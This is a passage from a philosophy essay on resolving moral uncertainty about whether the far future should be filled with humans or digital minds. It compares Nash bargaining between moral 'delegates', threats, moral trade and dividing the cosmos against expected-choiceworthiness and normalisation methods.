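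If the future can't be divided at all, the market approach needs lotteries too. Lloyd would hold a separate draw for each indivisible unit. If the units were galaxies, humans would almost certainly get close to a fifth of them, whereas a single draw would give humans all or nothing. Kaczmarek and colleagues also consider skipping the draw and taking whichever option would be most likely to win it. In their example of a runaway trolley, a person with 10% credence in a view that favours pushing a man onto the track would then never push him. They leave the choice open, and say that one of them finds randomising plausible while another finds it wildly unattractive. In Ines's case, skipping the draw would leave humans with nothing, because the digital-filled future has an 80% chance of winning.

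### What would happen anyway

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt also allow the fallback to come from outside the bargain. It might be the result of doing nothing, or of choosing the option that is best on non-moral grounds. Ines could use her best guess about how the future would go if she died without a will as the fallback.

Call the chance of a human-filled future in that default h and the chance of an empty one e. The agreement is then

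**x = h + e × (0.4 + 0.8n)**

The expression in brackets is the human share when the fallback is certain extinction. Humans keep the chance they already had, and the delegates bargain over the part of the future that would otherwise be lost. In the table's example, h = 0.2 and e = 0.3, so at n = 0 the share is 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.32. A delegate's attitude to extinction matters only in proportion to how likely extinction is.

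If the default carries no risk of extinction (e = 0), the delegates agree on the default, whatever Ines's credences are. Suppose the future would have a 90% chance of being human-filled if she did nothing. The agreement keeps that 90% chance, even though she gives 80% credence to a view that prefers digital minds, because the delegate for the other view won't consent to less. Deferring to the default makes sense among people, who are stuck with the status quo until they agree to change it. But Ines can write her will however she wants, and it is hard to see why an accident of history should count for more than her own beliefs.

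### Choosing what to threaten

In all these proposals, somebody other than the delegates determines the fallback. Nash (1953), in *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, extended his theory to parties that can make threats. Each party first commits to what it will do if they don't agree. These two commitments determine the fallback, and the parties then bargain as before. Since both can foresee the agreement, each chooses the threat that will improve its own share. Threatening to hurt the other side helps a party, but its position weakens if carrying out the threat would hurt the party itself more.

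Ines's delegates could play this game with the random dictator. Before the draw, each announces what it will do if it wins and there is no deal. The formula for an outside default then gives the agreement. If the human-preferring delegate announces a human-filled future, h is 0.2, which adds 0.2 to the human share. If it announces an empty future, e is 0.2, which adds 0.2 × (0.4 + 0.8n). Announcing an empty future therefore adds more when n is above 0.75. At n = 0.9, the threat raises the human share from 20% to 22.4%. At n = 1, it raises the share to 24%, the same as breaking the tie towards emptiness did.

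By threatening an empty future, this delegate loses 1 − n for each unit of the future it would have filled with humans. At n = 1 it loses nothing, while the total view loses 0.5 per unit. At n = 0 it would give up everything it hoped to gain from winning the draw, so the threat isn't worth making.

When n is below −0.5, the total view's delegate can also gain by threatening to choose an empty future if bargaining fails. This helps even though the delegate ranks that outcome last, because extinction is much worse for the human-preferring delegate. The threat cuts the human share from 20% to 13.6% at n = −0.6, and to zero at n = −1. When n is between −0.5 and 0.75, neither delegate gains by making a threat.

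The stakes are higher if a single delegate can ruin the entire future without winning any draw. The fallback is then either a lottery, which would give humans 20%, or an empty future, which would lead to an agreement giving them 0.4 + 0.8n. These shares are equal at n = −0.25. Above that point the human-preferring delegate does better by threatening extinction, and below it the total view's delegate does. One of them nearly always has a reason to make the threat, so the fallback becomes the empty future, with the same advantages and disadvantages as before.

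A delegate at n = 0.5 would choose an empty future over a 20% chance of a human one, so its threat is sincere. At n = 0 the delegate would rather have the lottery, so its threat depends on being able to bind itself to act against its own preference. Nash's model assumes that it can. In *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats*, Abreu and Pearce (2015) strengthen the case for his solution by developing a suggestion Nash made but didn't pursue. They consider parties who deal with each other indefinitely and can sign contracts, which makes enforcing threats much less of a problem than in Nash's one-off game. Ines writes one will, so her delegates are closer to the one-off case.

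### Extortion between value systems

Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), by Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill, discusses threats among people with different values who share a future. In one example, Bob cares a lot about the mistreatment of animals and Alice doesn't care at all. Alice can threaten to mistreat many animals unless Bob hands over resources, which she will use for things he considers worthless. Whether or not he gives in, Bob will probably think the world is worse than it would have been without Alice. In an ordinary trade, both sides can welcome the deal and neither objects to how it is enforced.

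Moorhouse and MacAskill worry most about threats that are carried out. On many moral views, bad things weigh more than good ones or take fewer resources to produce, so a small fraction of resources spent carrying out threats could cancel most of the value of the future. Successful threats also do damage, because people with the correct moral view may be less willing to use extortion and could lose most of their resources to people who are willing. Moorhouse and MacAskill say they haven't looked into the subject deeply and that little public writing about it exists, partly because learning about threats can make them more likely.

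Alice has little to lose by making her threat because she is indifferent to animals, and a humans-or-nothing delegate is in the same position with regard to extinction. Some threats may be worse than extinction. Suppose a delegate at n = 0 is indifferent between digital minds and nobody, and also doesn't care whether digital minds suffer. It could threaten to fill the future with miserable ones. If the total view considers that future as bad as a happy digital one is good, d₂ falls to −1 and the human share rises to 80%, twice what the threat of extinction achieves. Few people hold such a view. The intuition of neutrality doesn't cover lives full of suffering, and anyone who counts digital suffering as bad would be threatening an outcome that is bad by their own view.

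Moorhouse and MacAskill's comparison with a world without Alice is harder to apply inside one person. If Alice had never existed, her resources wouldn't have gone to Bob, but if Ines dropped the human-preferring view, its share would go to the total view. The total view's delegate is therefore worse off for having a rival, even when the rival threatens nothing. A better test might be whether a delegate would do the same thing if nobody else were affected. A delegate at n = 0 would fill its share with humans, so announcing that it will leave the share empty is a threat. At n = 1 the test doesn't settle whether the announcement is a threat, because the delegate would have been equally happy to fill its share or leave it empty.

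### Can one part of a mind threaten another?

Kaczmarek and colleagues motivate their theory by asking what a flesh-and-blood Peter Singer and Shelly Kagan would do if they had to settle a case together. Real people sometimes threaten each other, and a theorist who borrows the idea of bargaining from human life but leaves out the parts that give unwelcome results should explain why. Allowing threats would also mean that the theorist no longer has to choose the fallback, because Nash's two-stage game would derive it from the delegates' own preferences and powers.

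But a threat works because its target can't stop the person making it, and Ines can stop both of her delegates. If they deadlock, she would have to arrange for the future to be empty herself, and she has 80% credence in a view on which this is the worst possible result. The view in which she has the remaining 20% credence doesn't recommend it either, unless n is at least 1. Nash's game assumes that each party can act on its own, but a moral view that Ines finds plausible has only the power she gives it.

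Allowing threats would also let a view gain influence by giving little weight to something that matters greatly on rival views, which is no evidence that the view is true. Views that forbid extortion would presumably have to send delegates who won't practise it, and for that reason alone they would lose influence to views that permit it. Kaczmarek and colleagues describe Nash's conditions as conditions on good-faith bargaining, which suggests that they don't mean to allow threats, although they don't discuss the question.

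One difficulty with ruling out threats is that they are easy to confuse with sincere refusals. At n = 0.5, the human-preferring delegate really thinks a 20% chance of a human-filled future is worse than extinction. If Ines uses the Pareto frontier or the random dictator as her fallback, she imposes an outcome that this delegate would veto if it could. She can answer that it never had a veto. It was entitled to a fifth of the influence over her decision, and it would have used that to choose humans rather than extinction.

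Ray and Vohra (2024) suggest a way to give threats a smaller role. They study bargaining in which groups of players can threaten to break away. In their solution, a threat limits which agreements are acceptable, but the parties don't measure their gains from it as they do from a fallback. We can apply this idea to Ines's two delegates, though doing so goes beyond the paper, by using the worst points on the Pareto frontier as the fallback and requiring that humans get at least n. At n = 0, the requirement has no effect and humans get 20%. At n = 0.5, they get 50%, which is enough to make the agreement no worse than extinction for their delegate, but well below the 80% they got when extinction was the fallback.

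This compromise still lets the delegate base its veto on an outcome it cannot bring about. For a decision inside one person's head, it seems better to exclude threats altogether, either by taking the worst points on the frontier or by giving each view its own share and having it break ties in its rivals' favour. With either method, humans get 20% at every n up to 1. The drawback is the same as at a = 0.99, where the total view would lose little by giving up the rest of the future, but its delegate keeps 80% of it anyway. If the delegates stood for real people who could each destroy the future, Ines could not choose the fallback, and a rule against threats would work only if somebody could enforce it.

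## When does such a view trade, and when does it refuse?

So far Ines's delegates have bargained only over who fills the future. On a single question, when one delegate gains, the other usually loses. If they bargain over several questions at once, each can give way on something it hardly cares about in return for something it cares about a great deal. The obvious concession for the human-preferring delegate is on whether there is a future at all, since the total view's delegate cares far more about that than it does.

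### Settling two questions together

Suppose Ines's will must also assign a budget, which can go either to survival work, meaning efforts to prevent extinction, or to help for people alive today. The total view's delegate wants survival work and a digital-filled future. The human-preferring delegate wants help for present people and a human-filled future. The total view's delegate gives 10 points to the budget and 1 to who fills the future, and the human-preferring delegate gives 1 and 10. (As before, the calculations are new unless the text credits a source.)

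| Package | Points for the total view | Points for the human-preferring view |
|---|---|---|
| Survival work, digital-filled future | 11 | 0 |
| Survival work, human-filled future | 10 | 10 |
| Help for present people, digital-filled future | 1 | 1 |
| Help for present people, human-filled future | 0 | 11 |

Suppose Ines has equal credence in the two views and the fallback is each delegate's worst point on the Pareto frontier. If the delegates settle the questions separately, they toss a coin over each, so each delegate can expect 5.5 points out of 11. If they settle them together, they can agree on survival work and a human-filled future, which gives each of them 10 points. The Nash solution picks this package for any credence between 1/11 and 10/11 in the human-preferring view. At a credence of 0.2, humans would have a 20% chance of getting the future if the delegates discussed it on its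 own, but they are certain to get it if the delegates bargain over the budget too. Below 1/11, humans' chance of getting the future is eleven times the credence in the human-preferring view, so a credence of 5% gives them a 55% chance.

This deal works because the total view's delegate cares much more about survival than about who survives, which is plausible only if *a* is close to 1. Suppose the survival work raises the chance of a future from 50% to 60%. If we ignore the good done to present people, a human-filled future with the survival work is worth 0.6*a* to the total view, and a digital-filled future without it is worth 0.5. Its delegate would therefore give up the digital future for the survival work only if *a* were above about 0.83. If *a* were 1/120, the survival work would have to multiply the chance of a future by more than 120. If the survival work raises the chance by less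 than the deal requires, both delegates care most about who fills the future. If each gave that question 10 points and the budget 1, every package would give them 11 points in total, and they would gain nothing by combining the questions.

The table may also overstate what the human-preferring delegate gives up. Once humans are sure to inherit any future that exists, a delegate with n below 1 has its own reason to want the survival work, because it prefers a human-filled future to an empty one. It is completely indifferent to that work only at n = 1.

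Jenny's dilemma about killing and donating has the same structure. In Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's numbers, each view's utilities run from −10 to 10. Tossing a separate coin for each decision has an expected value of 0 on both views, while letting the two people die and funding the work on extinction is worth 9 on both. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt call this dependence on how one groups decisions the problem of small worlds. Nobody can consider every decision of a lifetime at once, so a usable theory should give roughly the same answer whether one considers a few decisions or many. Bargaining fails this test, but maximising expected choiceworthiness passes it if every moral view treats the issues as separable. Ines's questions don't quite meet that condition, because on the total view it matters less who would fill the future if there probably won't be one.

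Plant doesn't think this counts against bargaining in principle, since planning a life is complicated even for someone with no moral doubts. In his example, a student has 40% credence in a view that favours reducing existential risk and 60% in one that favours relieving poverty. She must choose a career and decide where to donate. If the delegates negotiated each decision separately, she would split both between the two causes, but a split career is likely to fail. If they negotiate over both together, she might specialise in one cause and donate much more to the other. This is sensible advice, but the difficulty remains. For Ines, combining two questions raises the human chance from 20% to 100%. That difference is far too large to dismiss as an approximation error, and adding a third question could change the answer again.

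Delegates can also trade over time. Plant imagines a diner who has some credence in the view that eating factory-farmed meat is seriously wrong, and more in the view that it is permissible. The second view's delegate barely minds ordering salad, so it agrees in exchange for something later, such as more charity work. If the will is Ines's last decision, her delegates can't rely on later favours, so they have to write both sides of the bargain into the will.

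### Trades between people

People with different moral views can make the same kind of deal. Ord's *Moral Trade* (2015) defines moral trade as trade made possible by differences in the parties' moral views. In one example, Victoria is a vegetarian who worries about the suffering of farmed animals, and her friend Paul gives a tenth of his income to fight poverty but thinks animals don't matter morally. Victoria agrees to give 1% of her income to fight poverty if Paul becomes a vegetarian. Paul's indifference to animals makes him a good trading partner because he has no moral objection to protecting them. He gives up only a little convenience, and in return several hundred dollars a year go to a cause he cares about.

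Trade is possible even when two people want opposite things. For example, Rebecca plans to give $1,000 to a gun rights charity and Christopher plans to give $1,000 to a gun control charity. Because their donations would cancel out, they both give the money to Oxfam instead. Plant warns that such deals can fail when one side has far more to spend. If one view has £1,000 to increase the population and its opponent has £1 to reduce it, the first may prefer to spend its money as planned and accept the slight opposition. But Ord's solution for unequal donations also works here. Each side gives £1 to the compromise charity, and the richer side spends its other £999 as planned. If both sides consider the compromise charity nine-tenths as good as their own, both do better than they would without the deal.

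*Gains from Trade through Compromise* (Tomasik, 2013) applies the idea to control of the distant future. It imagines deep ecologists, who want to preserve wild ecosystems, racing animal welfarists, who want to end the suffering in them, to build the first artificial general intelligence. The winner will decide everything. If each side has an even chance of winning, and values victory at 100 and defeat at 0, each can expect 50. They could instead agree to remove 60% of the suffering animals, starting with those the ecologists care about least, such as insects that larger animals don't depend on. Tomasik suggests this might be worth 60 to each side. Both gain because their top priorities don't fully overlap.

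Ord thinks lack of trust is the main practical obstacle to moral trade. Victoria needs to know that Paul is keeping his promise and, what is especially hard to establish, that he wouldn't have become a vegetarian anyway. Someone bargaining on behalf of the human-preferring view could exploit this difficulty by claiming to be indifferent to extinction and demanding something in return for supporting survival work they already favoured. Ines's delegates can't bluff like this because they know each other's preferences.

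### Dividing the cosmos

Delegates may be able to trade within a single question if they value different parts of the future. In an essay for Forethought, Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine a society in which most people have common-sense values and a smaller group accepts total utilitarianism. The majority could turn the Milky Way into the utopia it wants, and the total utilitarians could have all the other reachable galaxies. Each group would then get a future almost as good, by its own standards, as if it had controlled everything.

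*Sharing the World with Digital Minds* gives illustrative numbers for a similar bargain. If digital minds that benefit greatly from resources get 99.99% of them and humans get 0.01%, the result is about 99.99% as good as possible on the total view. From an ordinary human perspective, it might be more than 90% as good as giving humans everything, because digital minds would make the world so rich that even a tiny share would be far more than humans have now.

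The Nash solution supports this compromise over a wide range of credences. Suppose the human-preferring delegate's utility rises steadily from 0 to 0.9 as the human share grows from nothing to 0.01%, and then steadily to 1 as the share grows to 100%. If the fallback is each delegate's worst point on the frontier, the delegates settle on exactly 0.01% for humans at any credence in the human-preferring view between 0.01% and 90%. Raising the human share to 0.01% greatly benefits the human-preferring delegate, but any further increase would cause the total view's delegate to lose much more utility than the human-preferring delegate gained.

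A delegate like this wants a flourishing human civilisation and doesn't mind what happens elsewhere, so its n is probably close to 0. A delegate whose n is close to 1 gets almost none of what it wants from a human Milky Way surrounded by billions of digital galaxies. Dividing the cosmos therefore satisfies people who love humanity far more than it satisfies people who dislike humanity's successors, although both groups rank the human-filled future above the digital-filled one.

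Moorhouse and MacAskill are also doubtful about trade between views on which value rises in proportion to resources, without limit, and depends on using them in a very particular way. In Tomasik's example, one agent wants as many paperclips as possible and another wants as many staples as possible. If neither minds risk and each treats all resources alike, they gain nothing by dividing the universe instead of gambling for it. They can still trade if they need different materials. Humans might want rocky planets at a comfortable distance from a star, for example, while digital minds might mainly want energy.

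Another way out is what Moorhouse and MacAskill call a hybrid good, which satisfies both sides with the same resources. For example, people who value only bliss and people who value mainly wisdom could create beings who have both. For Ines, the hybrid might be human minds running on computers. If the total view's delegate likes these as much as any other digital minds, and the human-preferring delegate considers them 0.7 times as good as biological humans, then neither has a reason to choose a future of wholly nonhuman digital minds. But if the human-preferring delegate cares about human bodies, it will consider the hybrid no better than any other digital future.

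Any division also has to last. Shulman and Bostrom think this is harder than finding a good compromise, because humans would be living beside far more numerous and capable neighbours. They suggest creating a large majority of contented digital minds who want to preserve the arrangement. Distance also makes a division harder to enforce. Tomasik calculates that an assembly at the centre of the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours, would wait 55 million years for messages from the edge, and its decisions would take just as long to get back. He therefore thinks it would be easiest to divide the universe before the first probes leave, though he doubts that digital agents would keep the same goals for billions of years.

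### Humans or nobody

If the fallback is an empty future, a human-preferring delegate at n = 1 rejects everything except a wholly human future, which it rates no better than the empty one.

Nash's formula gives no answer here, but Ines can still see that a human-filled future is better than an empty one on the total view and equally good on the other. If her delegates never pass up an option that is better for one of them and worse for neither, they choose the human-filled future.

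Ord discusses a similar impasse, in which two people plan to spend a Sunday afternoon on separate projects. They would achieve more by working together, but each thinks that joining the other's project would be slightly worse than working alone. Ord suggests that they could take turns if the situation will recur, toss a coin, or have one of them compensate the other, perhaps by redirecting a charitable donation. Ines's delegates can't take turns, because there is only one future. A coin toss doesn't help either, because at n = 1 any chance of a digital-filled future makes a gamble worse than emptiness.

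The delegates can reach a deal if the total view's delegate offers compensation. Suppose it agrees to spend the budget on people alive today, which the human-preferring delegate values at 0.1 on its scale. The human-preferring delegate will then accept any human share above 90%. If a = 1/120, Ines has a credence of 0.2 in the human-preferring view, and spending the budget this way loses the total view 0.02 on its own scale, the Nash solution gives humans about 92% of the future. The total view's delegate ends up with about 0.07, compared with 0.008 if humans got everything.

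Uncertainty about n can also make a deal possible. Suppose Ines is sure she wants to represent the human-preferring view, but is 90% confident that n is 1 and 10% confident that it is 0. A single delegate who averages the two has n = 0.9 and will accept a 90% chance of a human-filled future. But if she appoints a separate delegate for each version, the one with n = 1 can still refuse. Averaging also assumes that the difference between a human-filled and a digital-filled future matters equally on both versions, and bargaining was supposed to make such comparisons between moral views unnecessary.

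### No digital minds anywhere

Some people might object to digital minds even in a galaxy that no human will ever visit. The economists Cowen and Tabarrok use "meddlesome" to describe preferences about what other people do, even when it doesn't directly interfere with one's own life. They usually give such preferences little moral weight. Ines can't dismiss her delegate so easily, because it represents a moral view, and moral views often condemn things that happen far away, such as torture in another country.

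Suppose the delegate gives a future no value unless everyone in it is human. Then even a 99.99% human future is worth nothing to it, so it gains nothing from dividing the cosmos. It may still accept a gamble, since a 20% chance of a wholly human future is worth a fifth as much to it as a certain one. Tomasik describes an agent with a milder form of this preference, who thinks the value of a happy brain grows with the square of its size. For this agent, half the matter in the universe is worth only a quarter as much as all of it, so an even chance of getting all of it is twice as good as a guaranteed half. Tomasik thinks such agents are rare.

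A trade is easier if the delegate objects less to digital minds that are farther away. Suppose it attaches 90% of its concern to the Milky Way and 10% to everywhere else, so that a human Milky Way with digital minds in all the other galaxies is worth 0.9 to it. At n = 0.8, it prefers this to an empty future. At n = 1, it still refuses, but the shortfall is only 0.1, so a small additional concession would be enough. The total view's delegate gives up very little, because by Tomasik's figures the Milky Way has about a thousandth of the stars in the Virgo Supercluster, and there are many more galaxies beyond that.

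A delegate that didn't have to bargain might impose its preference. Moorhouse and MacAskill warn that under majority rule, a majority could ban something it doesn't especially value, even if a minority values it highly. According to the total view, a ban on digital minds in distant galaxies could eliminate nearly all of the future's potential value, while protecting something most voters had thought little about.

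### Priorities that nothing can outweigh

On some moral views, one consideration has lexical priority over another, meaning that no amount of the second can make up for the slightest loss of the first. Similarly, a dictionary lists "azure" before "baa" because "a" comes before "b", whatever letters follow.

Views like this don't fit the bargaining model well. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt assume that every view follows expected utility theory, but acknowledge that some don't. Views with lexical priorities are one example, because no finite exchange rate can represent those priorities. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt don't know how to extend their method to such views, but they point out that maximising expected choiceworthiness has the same limitation.

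Even without a utility scale, we can work out what a lexical delegate would accept, which depends on what it ranks first. If it ranks a human-filled future first, it would give up the entire budget for an extra one-in-a-million chance of one. It would accept the bundle of survival work and a human-filled future, and it would prefer even a tiny chance of such a future to certain emptiness. It would refuse only a deal that lowers the chance of a human-filled future in return for something else.

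If the delegate's priority is instead that no digital minds ever exist, it refuses every agreement that carries any chance of them, whatever it is offered in return. The total view's delegate then has to choose between a wholly human future and no future at all.

A delegate could reach agreement if its top priority were limited. For example, it might insist above all that a thriving human civilisation survive, without insisting that the civilisation cover the universe. Tomasik notes that guaranteeing humanity's survival should take only a small share of the resources of the cosmos. Once the other delegate has guaranteed that survival, the first can bargain over everything else.

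Human negotiators sometimes refuse for psychological reasons that look similar. According to Tomasik, offering people money to give up a sacred value, such as a claim to a holy place, tends to make them less willing to compromise, but they are more willing if the other side gives up something sacred in return. A mediator between real people who disagree about digital minds might therefore offer permanent protection for human communities instead of cash. The finding applies less to Ines's delegates, who aren't insulted by an offer of money. If a moral theory really gives something lexical priority, changing the form of compensation makes no difference.

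An absolute rule about one's own conduct leaves more room for trade between people. Ord points out that someone who believes it would be wrong to tell a lie themselves may think it permissible to persuade someone else to tell it. Similarly, a person who believes that she must never create digital minds might agree not to interfere with a neighbour who does. Ines can't use this solution when the bargaining is between her own delegates, because she has to sign the will herself, whichever delegate proposes a bequest to fund digital minds.

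### Offers that are neither better nor worse

If the delegate considers an empty future incomparable with both filled ones, it is unclear whether it would refuse anything. An offer incomparable with the empty fallback is neither at least as good as it nor worse. A strict delegate rejects such an offer because it requires offers to be at least as good as the fallback, but a more relaxed delegate, which only requires that they not be worse, has no reason to reject it.

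Suppose the reasonable values of n run from 0 to 1. If the delegate accepts an offer only when it is at least as good as emptiness on every reasonable value, it refuses any future that isn't wholly human. If it accepts every offer that isn't worse than emptiness on at least one of them, it agrees even to a wholly digital future. The moral view is the same in both cases and doesn't determine which rule the delegate should follow.

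Side payments have to be large to sway a strict delegate, who, like Sartre's student, may remain undecided after a small improvement in the offer. If humans have a 40% chance of getting the future, the delegate needs a payment worth 0.6 before the offer is at least as good as emptiness for every value of n. If n can be as high as 1.2, even a guaranteed human future needs a payment of 0.2.

Averaging the values of n would give the delegate a definite position, but it would also change Ines's view. Someone who doesn't know which of two routes is shorter can weigh the probabilities, but someone who thinks that neither future is better, and that they aren't equally good either, isn't missing any information. Averaging would be appropriate only if Ines had mistaken uncertainty about the right value of n for incomparability.

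A different fallback, such as the random dictator, avoids the problem because the delegate can still compare filled futures with each other. Ord observes that one can rule out inferior options without assuming that all options are comparable, although the argument becomes less elegant.

### A deadlock between two indifferent views

In all these cases, only the existence-indifferent delegate refuses, because the total view's delegate accepts any filled future over an empty one. If we replace the total view's delegate with a second existence-indifferent one, bargaining can fail even when neither delegate's view is extreme.

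Suppose Ines has some sympathy for the weaker version of Shiller's principle, on which whoever exists should be as well off as possible but nobody needs to exist. The principle's delegate values a digital-filled future at 1 and a human-filled one at 0. The human-preferring delegate reverses these values, and both value an empty future at 0.6. If the future will be empty unless they agree, the human-preferring delegate refuses any human share below 60% and the principle's delegate refuses any above 40%, so no division is acceptable to both. Humans would get 88% if the human-preferring delegate bargained with the total view's delegate instead, with a = 0.5 and a credence of 0.2 in the human-preferring view.

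Changing the fallback doesn't necessarily prevent an empty future. If each delegate's fallback is its worst point on the frontier, an empty future becomes an attractive compromise. Each delegate ranks it below its own favourite but above the other's, and values it at 0.6, compared with 0.5 for a coin toss between the two favourites. The Nash solution selects the empty future for any credence between 0.4 and 0.6 in the human-preferring view. If that credence is 0.2 and the opposing view has 0.8, the solution is an even gamble between a digital-filled future and an empty one.

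A third delegate can prevent this result. Suppose Ines has 40% credence in each of the two indifferent views and 20% in the total view, with a = 0.5. Under the same fallback, humans get about 46% of the future and digital minds 54%, with no chance of an empty future. This happens because the two indifferent delegates lose only a little by giving up the chance of an empty future, while the total view's delegate gains a great deal. But if the fallback is an empty future, the total view's delegate cannot break the deadlock by its influence alone, because the other two still refuse every division.

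To get an agreement, the total view's delegate has to change what the two indifferent delegates are offered. An even split gives each of them 0.5, and each needs more than 0.6, so side payments worth slightly over 0.1 to each would be enough. If both care less about distant galaxies, or are satisfied by a limited region, they might value half the cosmos at 0.7 and need no side payment. Uncertainty about the value of emptiness could also help. If each delegate represents belief split evenly between 0.6 and 0.2, and uses the average of 0.4, both will accept any human share between 40% and 60%. If neither condition holds, the total view's delegate should be willing to concede almost anything for an agreement, since it is the only one of the three that considers an empty future the worst outcome.

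## Do other methods for moral uncertainty treat these views better?

Much of the power of Ines's human-preferring delegate came from its ability to refuse a bargain. Maximising expected choiceworthiness averages the views' scores, weighted by credence, so it gives no view a veto and needs no fallback. We compare this method and others with the Nash solution, keeping p = 0.2 and a = 0.5 except where stated. The calculations for Ines are again new.

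### Adding up scores in a common unit

The scores need a common unit. Let the total view's preference for a digital-filled future over an empty one count as 1, and let w be the strength of the human-preferring view's preference for a human-filled future over a digital-filled one. The expected scores are then:

- digital-filled future: 0.8 × 1 = 0.8
- human-filled future: 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × w = 0.4 + 0.2w
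- empty future: 0.2 × w × n

The digital-filled future wins unless w is above 2. The value of n affects only the score of the empty future, which can't win as long as n is at most 1. So being indifferent to extinction gives the human-preferring view no extra influence. At n = 1, where Nash's formula gave no answer, that view has no effect on the choice between a human-filled future and an empty one. The total view alone determines that choice, however little credence Ines has in the total view. Greaves and Ord described the extreme case in *Moral uncertainty about population axiology* (2017), though Jacob Ross and William MacAskill had noticed it earlier. Someone with 99.9% credence in a theory that ranks all options equally should choose exactly as if that theory didn't exist.

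The result now depends on w. One way to set w is to use a judgement that the views share. For example, two views might assign the same value to making a living person's life slightly better, and differ only on whether future people count. If that shared value sets the unit, far more is at stake on the total view than on the other view in any decision that affects a large future population.

Greaves and Ord give an example. Humanity can expect to last another million years, with 7 billion new people per century who each live for 100 years. The present generation could give up 0.1% of its lifetime wellbeing to reduce the risk of imminent extinction by 1 in 100,000. On the total view, the sacrifice saves the equivalent of 700 million lives and costs the equivalent of 7 million. A view that counts only present people sees just the cost. The total view therefore favours the sacrifice 99 times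 as strongly as the other view opposes it, and wins with a credence only about 1% as large. In a second example, about settling 100,000 planets, the ratio is 100 million. Greaves and Ord prove that, as the population at stake grows, the total view eventually outweighs almost every rival they consider, at any credence above zero. (The exceptions are "critical-level" views, which count only wellbeing above some threshold. Someone who also gives these views credence ends up following a kind of average of them and the total view.)

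Whether Ines's human-preferring view loses in this way depends on whether its preference grows with the size of the future. If having humans rather than digital minds matters only as much as the wellbeing of everyone now alive, and the digital-filled future contains 10,000 times that much wellbeing, w is 0.0001. Humans then get the future only if Ines is at least about 99.98% confident in the view.

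To avoid this fate, a view must oppose the total view's choice more and more strongly, without limit, as the population grows. Greaves and Ord doubt that any serious theory does so in their examples. But in Ines's case it isn't hard to find one:

- A view at n = 0 could value human lives exactly as the total view does and digital lives at nothing. Then w = 0.5, and humans get the future if the credence in this view is above 50%.
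- A view at n = 1 could give no value to human lives and count each digital life as bad to the same degree that the total view counts it as good. Then w = 1, and a credence above one third is enough.

The more hostile view needs less credence because it has more at stake. If digital minds are very efficient (a = 1/120), the more hostile view needs a credence of just under 50%, while the milder view needs 99.2%.

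Many people would call it fanatical to let a view with 1% credence settle humanity's future because the stakes are highest on that view. Greaves and Ord accept that such a result sometimes discredits the method. For example, a minuscule credence that it is good to set cats on fire shouldn't lead anyone to do it. But they think their own examples are closer to insuring a home against an unlikely fire, which is sensible. They argue that an honest enquirer should give the total view or its critical-level relatives at least 1% credence. They add that following the total view in these examples overrides only mild preferences.

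The second part of this defence is weaker for Ines. Most people have no strong objection to settling other planets, but many would strongly object to machines replacing humanity. Greaves and Ord don't claim to have refuted the fanaticism objection, and say it isn't unreasonable to reject expected choiceworthiness because of it.

### Giving each view an equal say

Another way to set the unit is to rescale the views so that none has more at stake than another. The simplest version gives every view the same range by scoring its best option 1 and its worst 0. For n between 0 and 1, Ines's numbers already have this form, so w = 1. The digital-filled future scores 0.8 and the human-filled one 0.6. Humans get the whole future if the credence in the human-preferring view is above one third, and none of it otherwise.

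*Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* argues that the most plausible way to give all theories an equal say is to equalise variance instead. Variance measures how widely a view's scores spread around their average across all the options, not just the best and worst. To equalise it, Ines divides each view's scores by their standard deviation, which is the square root of the variance.

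Both methods depend on which options Ines lists. The next table shows the credence above which humans get the whole future.

| Method and options | n = −1 | n = −0.25 | n = 0 | n = 0.5 | n = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either method, filled futures only | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Equal ranges, all three futures | 50% | 38% | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Equal variances, all three futures | 50% | 40% | 37% | 33% | 37% |

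If Ines lists only the two filled futures, each view puts all its influence into the choice between them, and the view with more credence wins. If she adds the empty future, the total view uses half its range to separate a human-filled future from an empty one, so its preference for digital minds counts for less. At n = 0 and a credence of 0.4, adding the empty future switches the result under variance normalisation from digital minds to humans, even though neither view would choose the empty future.

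So the empty future affects these methods much as it affected bargaining. A view on which extinction is very bad loses influence over who fills the future. At n = −1 extinction is equally bad on both views in this sense, so the two effects cancel. With variance, the result also depends on how Ines describes extinction. If she lists extinction by asteroid and extinction by plague as separate options, the threshold at n = 0 falls from 36.6% to 34.3%. As one remedy, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt suggest measuring the spread only among options on the Pareto frontier, which returns Ines to the results in the first row of the table.

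In every row, a credence of 0.2 is too low for the human-preferring view to get anything. Treutlein argues against using variance normalisation to choose a compromise because it can leave a party worse off than it would be with no compromise. That happens to the human-preferring view here, since it would get a fifth of the future if each view spent its own share of Ines's money.

But adding up scores doesn't always lead to all or nothing. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that a delegate gets 90% of what it wants if humans have just 0.01% of the cosmos. With equal ranges and n between 0 and 1, Ines should give humans exactly 0.01% at any credence between about 0.006% and 83%. Bargaining gave the same compromise over a similar range. The choice of method therefore matters much less for people who want a flourishing human civilisation than for people who want humans to have everything.

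Neither approach easily handles the view that an empty future is incomparable with both filled ones. Greaves and Ord exclude views with such gaps in their rankings, including Bader's, from their analysis. Newberry and Ord mention the worse possibility of "infectious incomparability", where, on one interpretation, a tiny credence in a view full of gaps makes all options incomparable. Ines could still choose between options that were certain to lead to the filled futures, because her delegate ranks those futures. The problem arises when her options carry different risks of extinction, as nearly all real options do.

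### A parliament that votes

Newberry and Ord recommend a rule they call proportional chances voting. Before each vote, delegates can trade votes, propose new options and make deals. As in Kira's case, they believe that an option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes. But the option with the most votes wins, because a lottery could select an option with hardly any support.

Suppose Ines's parliament has 80 delegates for the total view and 20 for the human-preferring view. If they vote only on who fills the future, the two sides can't trade, because moving a vote from one filled future to the other always makes one side worse off. The delegates expect a 20% chance of a human-filled future, but when Ines counts the votes, the digital-filled future wins 80 to 20.

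At n = 1, the 20 delegates would be just as happy to vote for an empty future, and they could threaten to do so. Because the total view's delegates believe in the lottery, they would move up to 20 of their own votes to the human-filled future to prevent this. But even if they moved all 20, digital minds would still lead by 60 to 40, so the threat would not change what Ines does.

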